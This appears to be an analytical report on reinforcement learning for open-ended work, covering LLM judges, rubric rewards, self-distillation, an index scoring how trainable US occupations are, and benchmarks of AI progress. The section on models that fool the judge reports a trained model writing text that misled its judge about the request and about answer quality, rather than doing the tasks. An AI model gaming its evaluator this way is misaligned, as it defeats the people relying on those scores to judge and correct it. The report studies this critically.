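| Picking the correct answer | 65.7% | 72.9% |
| Picking the answer users preferred | 65.9% | 66.3% |
| Hard pairs, correct in both orders | 48.6% | 60.0% |

The judge became much better at recognising correct answers but hardly any better at predicting what people like. The far larger DeepSeek-R1 matched users' preferences only 68.0% of the time. No judge could match every preference, because people disagree with each other, as InstructGPT's labellers often did.

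A judge that is wrong about a third of the time can still be useful if its errors are random. If 66% of its verdicts are right and 34% are wrong, the difference is 32 points, so the signal is about a third as strong as a perfect judge's. Averaging out the noise would take roughly 1/0.32², or ten times, as many comparisons. But if the judge consistently prefers longer or more confident answers, training on more comparisons only reinforces that preference in the model.

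### Kimi K2 as its own critic

A developer can also have the model judge its own work. The Chinese company Moonshot AI did this for Kimi K2, released in July 2025. In its announcement, the company gave the example of writing a research report as a typical task without a checkable answer, and described the model as "its own critic" for such tasks.

Moonshot first fine-tuned K2 on preference data to prepare it to judge answers. During reinforcement learning, K2 wrote several answers to each request and compared them in pairs, using rubrics for qualities such as clarity and objectivity. Moonshot also kept training K2 as a judge on the results of tasks with checkable answers. It wanted this judgement to carry over to writing and other open-ended work, and to stay current as K2's answers changed.

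Two of the rules targeted known ways of flattering a judge. An answer could not open by praising the user or the question, and it could not explain why it was good. But the rules against self-assessment also discouraged phrases such as "this may not be accurate", and Moonshot warned that K2 might therefore sound more certain than it should. In the loan memo, K2 could leave out a doubt about whether the contract allows the add-back.

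### Ultramarine

In October 2026, Paper Instruments applied rubric rewards to a wide range of office work. It trained GLM-5.3 Flash, an open model, on tasks in finance, law, consulting and operations, such as memos for company deals and timelines for lawsuits. The resulting model, Ultramarine 1 Flash, scored higher than GLM-5.3 Flash on each of six tests of professional work, by an average of 4.1 points, and used 6.5% fewer tokens.

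Paper Instruments considered using records of real work but decided against it because users leave too much unsaid. Someone who asks for the profit margins of the top ten medical technology companies may mean the top ten by revenue. A rubric based on revenue would penalise a model that ranked them by market value, which is just as reasonable. Experts can write clearer tasks, but writing many by hand is expensive, so the company generated all its tasks and rubrics automatically.

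On the company's own set of tasks, Ultramarine scored higher than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and came within three points of Claude Opus 5.5. It cost $0.13 per task, compared with $6.96 for Opus 5.5. The company reported these results itself and designed both the test and the training tasks. Ultramarine's base model is also small and inexpensive, so much of the price advantage probably existed before the training. The 4.1-point gain is better evidence for the method because it is measured against the model's own starting point.

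### Models that learn to fool the judge

A controlled academic test, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), gives more reason for caution. It followed the design that Gao and colleagues had used for reward models. A large model, gpt-oss-120b, scored a collection of answers as the "gold" judge. Smaller judges learned from those scores and then supplied the reward for training other models, while the gold judge measured the true result.

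When the small judges scored answers without reasoning first, the models eventually earned nearly perfect marks from their own judge while their scores from the gold judge fell. Larger judges, up to 14 billion parameters, only delayed the decline. Rubrics written by the gold judge did not prevent it either.

Judges that reasoned first gave better results, and longer reasoning helped. For a judge with 8 billion parameters, agreement with the gold judge rose as follows, on a scale where 100 is perfect:

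| Average length of reasoning | Agreement |
|---|---|
| 43 tokens | 79.9 |
| 200 tokens | 86.0 |
| 982 tokens | 89.3 |

The trained models' gold scores kept rising when the judge used the longest reasoning. Agreement on a fixed set of answers doesn't explain this success, because a judge that used rubrics without reasoning scored slightly higher on that measure, at 89.7, and training with it still failed. A judge that does well on ordinary answers can still misjudge the unusual ones that training produces.

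Liu and colleagues then read the most successful model's responses and found that it had stopped doing the tasks. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters had learned to write text that misled the judge about the request and the quality of the response. The gold judge still gave the model high scores after the researchers rewrote the judge's instructions to warn against this tactic.

The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. In the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, a popular test judged by GPT-4.1, the model scored 89.6%, between Google's Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). Two other models trained in the same way scored lower, so training doesn't always produce such an effective trick. But the result shows that checking with a second judge model is not enough to confirm that training worked.

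Gold scores began to rise quickly only after about 700 to 1,000 training steps. Gunjal and colleagues trained for 300 steps, with smaller batches, so their results don't show whether the rubrics would have kept working under longer training.

Reasoning judges also need a lot of compute. Liu and colleagues used as many GPUs to run the judge as to train the model. Having the judge compare answers in pairs made training about six times slower, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of answers.

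### What the criteria leave out

A poor rubric can teach a model the wrong thing even when the model isn't gaming it. One chemistry question in Gunjal and colleagues' data is about how "immulcifiers" affect solubility. The word appears to be a garbled form of "emulsifiers", but the model that wrote the rubric made explaining immulcifiers an important criterion. An answer could earn those marks by confidently explaining immulcifiers, but would lose them if it only pointed out the error.

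In their medical example, the question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient in the first four hours, and experts might disagree. The usual formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 for safety. An essential criterion requires the lower figure, so a doctor with good reasons to choose a different starting dose would fail that criterion.

Developers can reduce such disagreements by making the request more specific, as Paper Instruments does. Asking for the top ten companies by revenue, rather than just the "top ten", makes grading fairer. But part of a professional's job is to notice that "top ten" is ambiguous and ask the client what it means, and a model can't practise that if developers have already removed the ambiguity.

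It is harder to reward work for results that arrive later. A rubric can reward a memo about a deal for covering the risks that experts consider important, but it may take years to learn whether the deal was good. HealthBench has the same limitation, since its criteria describe a good reply but don't measure whether the patient recovered.

A firm could test its rubric by scoring old memos and comparing the scores with what happened afterwards. A standard test would need about 190 finished cases to reliably detect a correlation of 0.2 between scores and outcomes, and about 780 to detect a correlation of 0.1. A large firm might have that many records, but it would have to repeat the comparison after every major change to the rubric, and the outcomes would also depend on many things besides the memo.

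### Whether judges improve along with the models

The usual reply is that judges are language models too, so they will improve as the models they train improve. Some evidence supports this. Longer reasoning made judges more accurate in Liu and colleagues' tests. Stronger models can also write better rubrics. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiment, rubrics that GPT-4o wrote without reference answers led to a HealthBench score of 34.2%, compared with 31.9% for rubrics by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

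But a stronger judge helps only if it is also harder to fool, because the model being trained has many thousands of chances to find the judge's weaknesses and gets better at finding them. Liu and colleagues' gold judge was far more capable than the Llama model that fooled it.

Some researchers now update the grader as training goes on. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) describes a system that compares reports of successful and failed runs and proposes criteria to distinguish them. It gives priority to failures that no existing criterion caught, and it rewrites criteria that apply to nearly every run. *Reward Engine* (2026) describes testing a reward against counterexamples first, then keeping it fixed during use. After repairing the reward, developers retest it on all the earlier cases.

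Both methods need some reliable knowledge of which work is good. Gunjal and colleagues' best rubrics also relied on such knowledge, which came from expert answers, and so did Kimi K2's critic, which was trained on checked tasks. Judges will probably improve fastest in fields where developers can keep supplying it.

### Learning from experience without a score

On-policy self-distillation avoids judges by having the model learn from itself, rather than from specialist models as in the distillation described earlier. The teacher and student are the same model, but the teacher's prompt includes extra information, such as the record of a long work session, while the student's prompt has only the task.

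Suppose an AI system spends a week preparing sales reports and learns from a manager's corrections that the firm leaves out returned goods. To transfer that lesson to the model's weights, the developer has the student attempt a sales report without the record of the week, and the teacher reads the attempt with the record in view. The update then works as it does with specialist teachers, except that both probabilities come from the same model. The signal for the token at position t is

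s_t = log π(y_t | x, c, y_<t) − log π(y_t | x, y_<t)

where x is the task, c is the extra information and y_<t is the attempt so far. If the model gives the word "excluding" a probability of 80% with the record in view and 10% without it, the signal is log 8 = +2.08. No one has to score the finished report.

*Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) notes that several groups proposed this method at about the same time in early 2026. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) used an expert's example answer as the extra information. On a test of choosing the right software tool, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters succeeded 42% of the time alone and 100% of the time when shown an example for the same request, so the model with the example was a good teacher for the model without it.

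They also used self-distillation to teach the model about natural disasters that happened after its pretraining data ended. Its accuracy rose from zero to 89%, compared with 80% after ordinary fine-tuning. On questions that depended only indirectly on the new facts, it scored 98%, compared with 80% after fine-tuning. When the model learned three skills in turn, self-distillation preserved the earlier ones, while they declined sharply under fine-tuning.

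Self-distillation depends on how well the model can use the extra information. On science questions, it did worse than fine-tuning for a model with 3 billion parameters, but 4 points better at 7 billion and 7 points better at 14 billion. It took about 2.5 times as much compute as fine-tuning.

The extra information can also be written feedback. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher error messages from failed programs, which let the model identify which parts of its attempt had caused the failure. The model reached 48.8% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 41.2% for an improved version of GRPO, and matched GRPO's final result with a quarter as many attempts. A judge's comments on a memo could serve the same purpose, but these experiments used programs with tests, so they don't show how well such comments would work.

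Researchers disagree about what the student learns. *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (2026) argues in its title that such teachers act as "thinking switches". That could explain some gains in reasoning, but not Shenfeld and colleagues' results on new disasters, because the model had no prior knowledge of those events.

Dwarkesh hopes that self-distillation will let AI learn from ordinary work. He imagines a model that works with someone for a week and, if it gets a thumbs up, transfers what it learned to its weights. Shenfeld and colleagues tested self-distillation on expert examples and short texts but left learning from user conversations to future work, so the use Dwarkesh hopes for is still unproven.

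Even the thumbs up is a kind of score, and a user may give one without noticing a mistake. If the manager had a special reason to exclude returns from one report, the model might learn to exclude them from every report. The model also can't learn from events outside the record. A record of lawyers spending a week preparing a court case can teach a model how they work, but it won't include the verdict, which may be another year away.

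## May 2026: scoring every US occupation

Pivot tables, loan memos and court cases show what makes individual tasks easy or hard to train, but not how much of the economy's work is trainable. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) addressed this by scoring every US occupation from 0 to 100 on how feasible it would be to train an AI model on its tasks by reinforcement learning. They published the scores as the RL Feasibility Index in May 2026 and later revised it with a newer AI model as the scorer, which changed the scores and some of the conclusions.

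### A list of tasks for every job

The index starts from O\*NET, a database that the US Department of Labor sponsors. O\*NET breaks each occupation into tasks and includes surveys on how people do them. The index uses a release with 17,951 tasks in 894 occupations.

Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock had already scored 18,156 O\*NET tasks in 2018 for *What Can Machines Learn and What Does It Mean for Occupations*, using a rubric for the machine learning of the time. Most occupations had at least some tasks suited to machine learning, but few looked fully automatable.

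The most widely used scores come from *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Eloundou and colleagues, a team led from OpenAI. They counted a task as "exposed" if access to a large language model could cut the time it takes by at least half without lowering its quality. The paper's best-known result, cited in *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026), is that 80% of US workers have at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% have at least half.

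Eloundou and colleagues assessed which tasks a model of early 2023 could help with. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink instead assess which tasks a model could learn, so a task that today's models do badly can still score high if it is easy to practise.

Both measures inherit the gaps in O\*NET. Lund and colleagues note that it describes American workplaces and has no separate category for data workers, whose labour AI systems depend on. It also treats a job as a list of tasks, which may leave out useful work such as an analyst noticing that 300 sales have no region. Eloundou and colleagues warned that their analysis would be largely invalid if most work doesn't break down into tasks in this way.

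### Eight scores for each task

The first scoring question is whether a task requires substantial physical work, such as manual labour or moving around. If so, the task gets 0 and no further scores, because the index covers only training environments that exist in software. This rule gives 43.9% of tasks a zero, up from 40.7% in the first version.

Each remaining task gets a whole-number score from 1 to 10 on each of eight dimensions. These dimensions largely overlap with the conditions that Wei, Karpathy and Dwarkesh proposed. The last column below shows invented scores for a payroll clerk's task of checking timesheets.

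| Dimension | A score of 1 | A score of 10 | Timesheets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Only rare experts can judge, and they disagree | A program gives a definite answer | 8 |
| Simulability | Needs live markets or people with real stakes | Already digital and very cheap to copy | 9 |
| Observability | Important information is unspoken or physical | All the information is in digital form | 8 |
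| Variability | Every case is unique | Every case has the same structure | 6 |
| Decision depth | Dozens of decisions that depend on each other | One step from input to output | 7 |
| Feedback | A rare, late and general verdict | Immediate feedback on each step | 8 |
| Tools | Complicated software with no way to script it | Text, code or a programming interface | 8 |
| Output | Nothing to inspect afterwards | A finished product to grade on its own | 9 |

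The task's score is

RLᵢ = (S̄ᵢ − 1) / 9 × 100

where S̄ᵢ is the average of the eight dimension scores for task i. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 9 stretches the scale so that all ones give 0 and all tens give 100. The timesheet scores add up to 63 and average 7.875, so the task gets 6.875 / 9 × 100 = 76.4.

In the first version, tasks that passed the gate scored highest on output (6.4 on average) and tools (6.1), and lowest on variability (3.7), decision depth (4.4) and verification (4.5). By these scores, the variety of cases is a bigger obstacle to training on digital work than the difficulty of checking it, which Wei's rule would not suggest.

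### From tasks to occupations

An AI model does all the scoring. Gemini 2.5 Flash did this in the first version and Gemini 3.8 Flash in the revision, with GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3 as checks. For each task, the model receives the full rubric, the task and the occupation's title. After the gate, it identifies the task's main output and the dimension most likely to limit training. It writes two or three sentences of justification before giving each score.

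The job title matters because the same task description, such as "Prepare reports", can refer to different work. A statistical assistant formats tables of numbers, while a chief sustainability officer weighs qualitative evidence and the views of interested parties, which is much harder to grade.

An occupation's score is the average of its task scores, weighted by workers' ratings of each task's importance on a scale of 1 to 5. These weights hardly matter, since the weighted and unweighted averages correlated at 0.999 in the first version. Weighting by time could make more difference. If a clerk has ten equally important tasks and spends 80% of the day on one of them, that task counts for only a tenth of the score. For this reason, the index in *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) weights tasks by their estimated share of working time.

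### Which occupations score high and low

Data entry keyers came first in the original ranking with 71.0, followed by correspondence clerks and proofreaders with 68.6 each. Data entry keyers, proofreaders and payroll clerks also score far above the median in the revised version. Dishwashers, stonemasons, floor layers and carpenters' helpers scored zero because all their tasks failed the gate.

The first version gave these averages for the highest and lowest occupational groups:

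| Group | Average score |
|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 49.2 |
| Computer and mathematical | 47.1 |
| Business and financial | 42.0 |
| Installation and maintenance | 11.3 |
| Farming, fishing and forestry | 10.8 |
| Construction | 8.2 |

Office support scores slightly higher than computing, although AI companies started with code. Clerical tasks probably vary less from case to case and need fewer decisions in a row, and both raise scores on the index.

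Another index gives similar results at the bottom of this ranking but not at the top. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, scored about 19,000 O\*NET tasks using Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks hard for people are often easy for computers, and the reverse. Maintenance, agriculture and construction scored lowest. Management, science and engineering scored highest, whereas Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink find that executives score lower than junior staff.

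In the revised index, scores are highest in the eighth of ten wage groups and at the middle levels of seniority. In the first version, scores averaged 33.6 for entry-level jobs, 36.7 for mid-level jobs and 26.8 for executives.

The relationship with pay is less stable than the peak suggests. For jobs held in October 2022, the first version found that an occupation paying 2.7 times as much as another at the same seniority would score 12.7 points higher. In the revision, the difference is −1.5 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Some of the data handling also changed between versions, so the new scorer may not explain the whole reversal. Whatever the cause, the claim that better-paid work is more trainable is unreliable.

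### How much the older scores already said

Across all tasks, the new index looks very like the old one. To compare them, Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink used three versions of the measure by Eloundou and colleagues, which differ in how they treat tasks that a language model could speed up only with additional software. The version called α gives these tasks no credit, β gives half credit and γ gives full credit. The correlations with the RL Feasibility Index, by occupation, are:

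| Older measure | All tasks | Only tasks that pass the gate |
|---|---|---|
| α, labelled by GPT-4 | 0.576 | 0.549 |
| β, labelled by GPT-4 | 0.912 | 0.379 |
| γ, labelled by GPT-4 | 0.888 | 0.005 |
| β, labelled by people | 0.854 | −0.102 |

The first version reported 0.88 and 0.15 for β with GPT-4's labels.

The gate explains most of the drop. Leaving the importance weights aside, an occupation's score on the new index equals

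(share of tasks that pass the gate) × (average score of the tasks that pass)

and the older measure behaves in nearly the same way, because it gives most physical tasks a zero too. Suppose a tenth of a roofer's tasks are digital, half of a nurse's and all of a clerk's. If both measures gave every digital task a random score averaging 50, the three occupations would still get about 5, 25 and 50 on each. The measures would agree almost perfectly without containing any information about digital work.

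Another reason the γ correlation disappears is that γ scores vary little across digital work. Because γ gives full credit to tasks that need extra software, nearly all digital work counts as exposed, and 294 of the 847 occupations with digital tasks reach the maximum score. Mouchel and colleagues point out that no data can settle how much credit such tasks deserve. Yet that choice determines whether the two measures agree moderately on digital work or not at all.

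More worryingly, people's judgements of which digital tasks a language model can speed up have no positive relationship with the new scores, whereas GPT-4's judgements have a moderate one. Some of that agreement may come from tendencies that AI scorers share. The two sets of labels can differ a lot for a single job, such as medical transcriptionist, where exposure is 0.23 under the human labels and 0.87 under GPT-4's.

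The index's overlap with the older measure also makes it hard to separate the effect of reinforcement learning on employment from that of AI in general. In the first version, occupations one standard deviation higher on the index had 2.9% fewer job openings after ChatGPT's release than would otherwise be expected. That estimate is weak (p = 0.085), and the gap seemed to open only after late 2024.

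### Plant operators and chief executives

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink are most interested in the occupations where the two measures disagree. They split each measure at its median, and 792 of the 888 occupations with employment data fall in the same half on both.

Another 48 occupations score low on the older measure and high on the new one, including nuclear reactor operators, railroad conductors and managers of biomass power plants. These jobs involve little text, so a chatbot wouldn't save much time. But much of the work is watching instruments and choosing among a limited set of actions. The conditions are good for practice because the instruments quickly show whether an action worked, each decision depends on few earlier ones, and engineers can simulate the equipment.

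The remaining 48, including microbiologists and chemical technicians, have the opposite profile. In the first version, the best-known examples were chief executives and musicians. No simulator can show whether a chief executive's acquisition was wise, and the real answer takes years, although the job looks exposed because a language model can draft speeches and summarise reports. A musician's work has no agreed score because listeners disagree about whether a song is good.

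| | Low exposure, high trainability | High exposure, low trainability |
|---|---|---|
| Share of US positions | 3.3% | 5.4% |
| Average salary | $75,798 | $122,970 |
| Managers or above | 11.5% | 44.2% |

This reasoning fits the theory well, but the lists of occupations depend heavily on the gate. When Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink repeated the split using only tasks that pass the gate, 150 occupations scored low on exposure and high on trainability, and only 17 of them had been in that category before. The restricted comparison is also odd, because it counts stone cutters as a whole occupation on the basis of one or two administrative tasks. Still, a railroad conductor's unusual position comes partly from the comparison with roofing and dishwashing, and partly from the job's digital work itself.

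### One fatal weakness

All eight dimensions count equally, so a task can score high even if it can't be trained at all. Suppose a task scores 1 on verification, because nobody can tell good work from bad and so there is nothing to reward, and 10 on everything else. The average is 71/8 = 8.875, which gives a score of 87.5. That is above the timesheet task and well above any occupation in the ranking.

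Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink defend equal weights by arguing that a task that can be checked perfectly but not simulated is no more trainable than one that can be simulated perfectly but not checked. That seems right, but it is a reason not to average. If neither task is trainable, both should score near zero, but the formula gives each 87.5. The first version of the paper also describes simulability as a prerequisite, without which training is impractical, yet gives it only an eighth of the weight.

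Multiplying the scores would give a task 0 if it completely failed a prerequisite. This method converts each score to a number between 0 and 1 by subtracting 1 and dividing by 9, then takes the eighth root of the product of all eight. The timesheet task, which is evenly good, gets 75.6 out of 100 instead of 76.4, while the uncheckable task falls from 87.5 to 0. However, a single mistaken 1 from the scorer would also reduce a good task to 0. Mouchel and colleagues instead have scorers divide each task into parts and label it according to the part that takes the most time, so AI's ability to speed up a minor part can't make the whole task look exposed.

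Averaging causes trouble when a task has one bad score among good ones. This was probably uncommon in the first version, because the eight dimensions mostly rose and fell together, with a single underlying factor accounting for 65% of the variation. Only access to tools was largely independent. But the scores may have moved together either because checkable tasks really do tend to be easy to simulate and observe, or because the AI model gives all eight scores in one response and its overall assessment of a task affects each of them.

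### Why counsellors score above the median

Counsellors score above the median on the revised index, although the rubric uses psychotherapy outcomes as an example of work whose quality professionals dispute. But the median across all tasks is low, at 28.9, because physical jobs bring so many zeros. An occupation with no physical tasks exceeds it with an average dimension score of just over 3.6 out of 10. Among tasks that pass the gate, the median occupation scores 56.4, equivalent to an average of about 6.1.

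An occupation can score near 30 either because all its work is digital but poorly suited to training, or because half its work is physical and the rest suits training well. Policymakers would need to distinguish these cases to know which workers would face better AI soon, but they can't do so from the score alone.

The prompt may also make counselling look more trainable than it is. According to the prompt, rubrics and step-by-step graders have shown that reinforcement learning is feasible for subjective tasks that can be broken into verifiable criteria. A developer could write criteria for a counselling session, such as whether the counsellor asks about the client's safety, but a session that meets them may not help the client. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, a model learned to fool its judge instead of doing the tasks, which is a reason to be careful with this assumption even for ordinary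 writing.

### Mistakes in a control room

None of the eight dimensions measures how much harm an error would do. A reactor operator's work can therefore score high on the same grounds as a payroll clerk's, even though a mistake at a reactor could do far more harm than a wrong timesheet, which can be corrected.

An AI system that makes 1,000 control decisions a day and gets 99.99% of them right still makes a mistake every ten days on average. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1 in 10,000, engineers would need about 30,000 decisions in a row without an error. Simulable work has a real advantage here, because a simulator can run that many decisions quickly. But this test would establish the error rate only in the simulator, and the decisions that matter most come in rare accidents, which its builders may not have imagined.

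The index can reasonably leave out high stakes, because they don't make a task harder to practise. They do make it harder to move from training a model on the task to letting it do the job. People also might not use a language model here, since conventional control software may be cheaper and easier to certify for a steady process with good instruments. The index deliberately excludes rule-based software and older kinds of machine learning.

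### AI models scoring AI

Asking AI models which tasks AI can do has given unstable results elsewhere. *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* (Yin, Vu and Persico, 2026) applied the rubric from *GPTs are GPTs* with three newer models. The tasks and instructions were identical, but the highest average exposure was 3.6 times the lowest, and agreement between models was as low as 57%. In estimates of AI's effect on employment by county, one model's scores gave a significant loss and another's an insignificant gain.

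Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* reports that one model put 3% of occupations at high risk and another put 51%. Claude 4.5 rated accountants highly exposed, while Gemini 2.5 ranked them much lower. Yin and colleagues call the approach circular because it uses the technology under study as the measuring instrument. In IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), Yin recommends reporting the range across several models instead of a single number.

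The revised RL Feasibility Index does much better on this test. Scores from Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3 correlate at 0.965 to 0.971. Averaging eight scores per task, and then many tasks per occupation, removes a lot of disagreement that a rubric with three or four labels would leave in.

Some of the agreement must also come from the gate, since any competent model can classify laying floors as physical work. Other work suggests that models agree less on other judgements. In *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026), fourteen models scored Chinese job advertisements. Their agreement was 0.92 (out of 1) on manual skill, 0.81 on exposure to language models and 0.57 on human complementarity. *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed* (2026) compared models on 114 tasks, using another AI-scored measure. Two Claude models' scores correlated at 0.77 with each other, but only at 0.41 and 0.31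 with those of an OpenAI model.

The three scorers also differ in their correlation with the older measure once the gate is removed, but the range is fairly narrow, at 0.379, 0.415 and 0.434. The change between versions of the index was larger, from 0.15 with Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.379 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Next year's models may therefore produce different scores, even though the three current models produce similar ones.

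According to Lund and colleagues, scores from the models that Yin's team tested differed most for supervisors and for jobs that mix mental and physical work. The occupations that make the new index distinctive, such as railroad conductors, cargo handling supervisors and power plant managers, are jobs of these kinds.

### A forecast, and only for software

Gemini was prompted to base its scores on methods that exist now or could plausibly exist within five years, including expected progress in AI judges and synthetic data. A high score can therefore mean either that a developer could start training now or that the tools are predicted to arrive by about 2031. Gemini is supposed to note in its justification when a score relies on future methods, so a reader could in principle separate the two cases.

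This outlook makes the index harder to prove wrong. If AI doesn't improve at a high-scoring task in 2027, the missing method may still be developed later. The prompt given to the scorer also includes the claim that advances in reinforcement learning will disproportionately improve AI on high-scoring tasks. A measure independent of that hypothesis would be useful for testing it.

A score of zero means that a task is outside the index's scope, not that machines can't learn it. Researchers also train robots by reinforcement learning, often in simulators, and language models have begun to control robots. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence is changing...and so are assumptions about its impact on jobs* (2026), a statement about the first version, says that stonemasons and floor layers are protected from automation by software, but that robotics may be moving quickly into their work.

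### Checking the index against the world

The first version's abstract says the rubric was developed with reinforcement learning experts and validated against confirmed cases of deployment. But Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink list comparisons with human experts' scores and observed adoption as next steps. Without those comparisons, the evidence for the index is mainly that its reasoning is plausible and that AI models give similar scores when they apply the rubric.

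Mouchel and colleagues offer one way to compare scores with adoption. They use records of which O\*NET tasks people do with Claude, and find that the older scores from *GPTs are GPTs* correlate with this usage at 0.640. That figure overstates the agreement, because Anthropic's measure counts a task as used only if those same scores rate it at 0.5 or more. Only 7.6% of matched tasks show any usage. A task can have no recorded usage because AI does it badly, companies are slow to adopt AI, or people use a different product.

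Current usage is an imperfect test of an index of what AI can learn. People often use Claude to write emails, whether or not reinforcement learning contributed much to that skill. A more informative test would be whether AI improves faster at high-scoring tasks than at low-scoring ones that started from the same level.

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink acknowledge that AI scorers may be biased, possibly in the same direction as GPT-4's older labels, and that their results cover only the United States. They also distinguish exposure from automation, which depends on costs, wages and the law. Some of the highest-scoring jobs pay little, which weakens the case for replacing their workers.

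The fixed costs of training are harder to recover on less common work, which includes many of the jobs that the older measure had missed. The 48 occupations with low exposure and high trainability average about 65,000 positions each, compared with about 176,000 for occupations that score high on both measures.

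## Late 2026: whether measured progress fits the pattern

If easy checking and easy repetition make a task trainable, AI should have improved fastest at work that has both. By late 2026, there were results from enough kinds of work for a rough comparison. The prediction is mainly about how quickly AI is improving, so a low score alone doesn't confirm it. Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, argues that sceptics often mistake a low score for slow progress.

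### Mathematics and physics with definite answers

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased model solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so the 372 are roughly 9% of the total. The Xena Project reported in November that about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after posting them because of a sign error, which formal checking is designed to catch.

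Less than two years earlier, DeepSeek had left proofs out of R1's training because it had no reliable way to check them, so such a large change fits the prediction well. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI disclosed how much of the model's training used checked proofs.

Physics calculations with a single right answer give a similar result. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., October 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 research calculations, each typically taking a world expert a day or less. The model got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3. Several of its answers were first marked wrong because the human solutions contained errors. The problems were unpublished, so the model couldn't have memorised the answers. The test doesn't cover choosing which calculation is worth doing, which is much harder to score.

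### Software and the time horizon

The best-known measure of progress in software is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an AI agent should succeed with a given reliability. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, has the model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

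P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If k = 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon would complete 77% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be a quarter of 27 hours, or 6.75 hours. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, not how long the model works on them.

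Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now reach 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025, the longest horizon was about an hour. They estimate that horizons double every 3.6 months, or grow about tenfold a year. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

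The exact time horizon is uncertain. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, forecast a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecast much too conservative. But the plausible range for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could already do nearly all the tasks in the test. In November, METR reported 27 hours on harder tasks, close to Cotra's original forecast. Harder tests are expensive to build, since timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours requires 3,200 hours of expert work.

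Two reanalyses checked the method in late 2026. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exactly known. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. A 27-hour horizon could then be as short as about 12 hours or as long as about 62. The doubling time could also be biased if METR's more skilled testers took the harder tasks, a possibility that remains untested.

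The other reanalysis questions whether multiplying the time horizon by the same factor is always equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used results from 228 tasks and 26 AI models, and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the earlier growth less impressive, but not the growth since March 2025, because the best models had already passed the 2-to-30-minute range by then.

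A newer model can also save people time on a task with a clear score. In a pilot for *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and they spent eight hours making a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. This speed-up of 1.8 times, on a single task, is far smaller than one might expect from the growth in horizons over a similar period.

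### Code that passes tests but isn't good enough

Software tests check only part of what a project needs. In August 2025, METR reviewed by hand the code Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written for 18 tasks from open-source projects. The code passed the projects' tests 38% of the time, but none of the passing code was ready to use without changes. Common problems included poor formatting and missing tests and documentation.

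METR followed this up in March 2026 with *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*. Maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed AI solutions that had passed SWE-bench Verified. They would have rejected roughly half, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions. If a model passes 80% of the tasks and maintainers would accept half of those solutions, it produces acceptable work on about 40% of the tasks.

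These studies covered models from 2025 and earlier, so the gap may be smaller now. Their results still fit the prediction in more detail than the headline scores do, because the models were better at the part of the job that a program checks than at the part that maintainers judge.

### OpenAI's own research tasks

OpenAI measured agents on the tasks its employees give them. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October agents working without help completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The results varied a lot by kind of work, with agents succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code that serves models to users.

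This fits poorly with a simple version of the rule, since programs can test serving code for both correctness and speed. The fuller version, which includes repetition, offers a partial explanation. A realistic test of serving code may need a large cluster of GPUs, which makes each attempt expensive. The code also has to fit a private system that the model saw little of in training. Monitoring may also be easier, because if most training runs are healthy, an agent that always reports no problem will usually be right. A fair comparison would need tasks of similar difficulty and results for each over time.

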